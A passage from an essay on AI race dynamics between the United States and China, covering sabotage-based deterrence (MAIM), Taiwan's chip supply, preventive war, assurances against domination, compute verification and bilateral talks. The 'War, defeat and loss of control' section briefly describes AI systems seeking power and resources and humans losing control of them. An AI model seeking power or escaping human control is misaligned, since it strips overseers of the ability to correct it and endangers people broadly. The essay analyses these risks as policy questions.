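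Rehman and colleagues make the more basic objection that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it. Since the loss is roughly the same, the state may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage would still be useful, because it would steer states away from the riskiest methods and force them to spend money on protection. This is plausible, but much weaker than the claim that states will not dare to race.

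The proposal also reverses McNamara's reasoning that a crisis is safer when each side's forces are well protected. Under MAIM, each side must leave its AI projects open to attack, and a state that hardens its data centres appears to be preparing a bid for dominance. But weak security would also expose the models to theft, and Brundage thinks both countries have an interest in keeping the most capable systems from terrorists and smaller states.

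**Controlled escalation.** In an earlier essay, Delaney and Peter Wildeford argued that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation that made nuclear deterrence work, and that victims may not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor identifying the attacker, since sabotage stops a project whoever carries it out. But a victim that cannot identify the attacker may blame the wrong state or retaliate on suspicion.

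The larger danger is that mild measures would fail. Abecassis argues that if sabotage only delays a project, the attacker must threaten other targets to deter a determined rival, which sharply raises the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja think that escalating gradually would let each side show its resolve and leave time to negotiate. Delaney agrees that this could make threats more believable, but notes that nuclear powers already tolerate cyberattacks, while missile strikes on a rival's civilian industry would be unprecedented.

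The comparison with Iran also supports the critics. The attacks of June 2025 only briefly delayed Iran's nuclear programme, and Iran had no nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, states would take similar action against rivals that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. MAIM is a reasonable prediction of how governments might behave if they became frightened enough, with covert sabotage slowing both sides, but the evidence that it would be stable is weak.

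### Taiwan's chips

A rival could also delay American AI development without attacking the United States. Companies in Taiwan make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island. Hendrycks and Khoja believe a powerful state could block the supply chain for months or years.

A blockade would stop new chips from arriving but would not disable those already in use. If the United States had seven times China's computing power when supplies stopped, it would still have seven times as much the next day. China would gain only if its own factories could then close the gap. American export controls could make a blockade more tempting, because China would lose less if the factories closed when it cannot legally buy their best products. Rendall and colleagues note, however, that the United States has repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its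 H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

China would be taking an enormous risk if it attacked Taiwan mainly to slow American AI. More likely, a crisis would begin over the island's status and AI would make it worse, because each side would also be thinking about who would control the chips. Delaney points out that attacks on AI companies in either country would seem less outlandish once fighting had started. Mueller adds that either side might attack them to pressure the other or weaken its economy.

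### War, defeat and loss of control

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, weigh war against two other dangers of racing. One is that a rival overtakes the state that started the race. The other, which they consider potentially the worst, is that people lose control of AI altogether. Even an AI system without hostile intentions could harm people by seeking power and resources, which would help it achieve almost any goal. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

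In their analysis, leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it. Convincing evidence that superintelligence was near would make governments more careful with their own systems, but also more afraid of those built by others.

The main counterargument is that a country with a lead can use it to make AI safer. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued this, much as Amodei has, and added that the United States could then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington could afterwards intimidate or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use the lead to improve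 safety. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator in the United States, a danger that Katzke and Futerman also raise.

These objections are strong if the United States could avoid a race. They are weaker if China would race regardless and take less care, so they depend heavily on the claim that China does not yet appear to be racing. Promises of good behaviour can remove only part of the motive for attack, because even a state that fully trusted its rival's intentions would have reason to fear an accident.

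### Whether the leader could reassure its rivals

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call such a use "trampling". The most obvious method is a public promise that the government would suffer for breaking. Today a government that breaks its word may lose votes at home and cooperation abroad. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. A state with a decisive advantage would also need much less cooperation.

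This is the commitment problem in an extreme form. A penalty that looks large now could be trivial compared with the gains from domination, so a government that intended to dominate could make the same promise, wait until it had the advantage and then break it. Even an honest promise might not last, because leaders leave office and those who remain may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach.

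Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling very difficult or impossible. One of their ideas is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI model's behaviour. Delaney points out that the model would also have to block attempts to build a successor without that rule, and that the United States might not want to restrict itself so tightly.

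However, a promise not to dominate others might prevent a war even if it is only partly believable, because a rival may also doubt that a decisive advantage is possible or that the United States will get one. In the earlier example, missile strikes were worthwhile if the chance of domination was above 20 per cent. A rival that was certain the United States would get a decisive advantage would hold back only if it put the chance of being dominated below 20 per cent. If it saw an even chance that such an advantage was possible, and an even chance that the United States would get it if so, it could hold back while believing there was up to an 80 per cent chance that the United States would use the advantage to dominate it. The promise might also need to last only until the rival caught up.

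Hardware could provide firmer guarantees than promises can. In the Perry World House volume, Brundage describes special-purpose devices that could confirm, without revealing other secrets, that certain properties of an AI system had not changed. States could also account for how they used their chips. Each chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second, so inspectors who knew how many chips a country had could work out how much computing was unexplained. If a country with a million chips accounted for 95 per cent of their capacity, the rest would equal the capacity of 50,000 chips running all the time.

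Whether 50,000 chips would be safe to ignore depends on what they could do, and they could do more as methods improved. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence with widely available hardware, which counting chips could not prevent. Hardware guarantees could therefore provide only temporary security. Brundage warns that earlier arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation, so work on verification would have to start long before a crisis.

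Abecassis would apply deterrence earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are much easier to monitor than research, and a state that crossed this threshold would still be far from superintelligence. This approach would delay the benefits of advanced AI, and neither government has shown much willingness to accept that.

Other proposals from RAND put less weight on threats. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, which it could do without an agreement and however fast AI advanced. A country that could survive being behind for a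 while would have less reason to attack the country ahead. The scientific advisers of 1949 reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed on very little about AI. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. The agreement addressed the danger of automated launch decisions but put no limit on the AI that either country could develop.

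By late 2026 neither side had accepted such a limit. Trump played down calls for a slowdown in September, and China rejected Amodei's proposal for one. The dialogue that the two leaders and Putin promised at Shenzhen in November was about nuclear risks.

Rendall and colleagues propose starting with safety research, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. They suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums and sharing methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Moscow did not have to accept inspections or give up weapons in return, and an exchange on AI safety could begin on similar terms.
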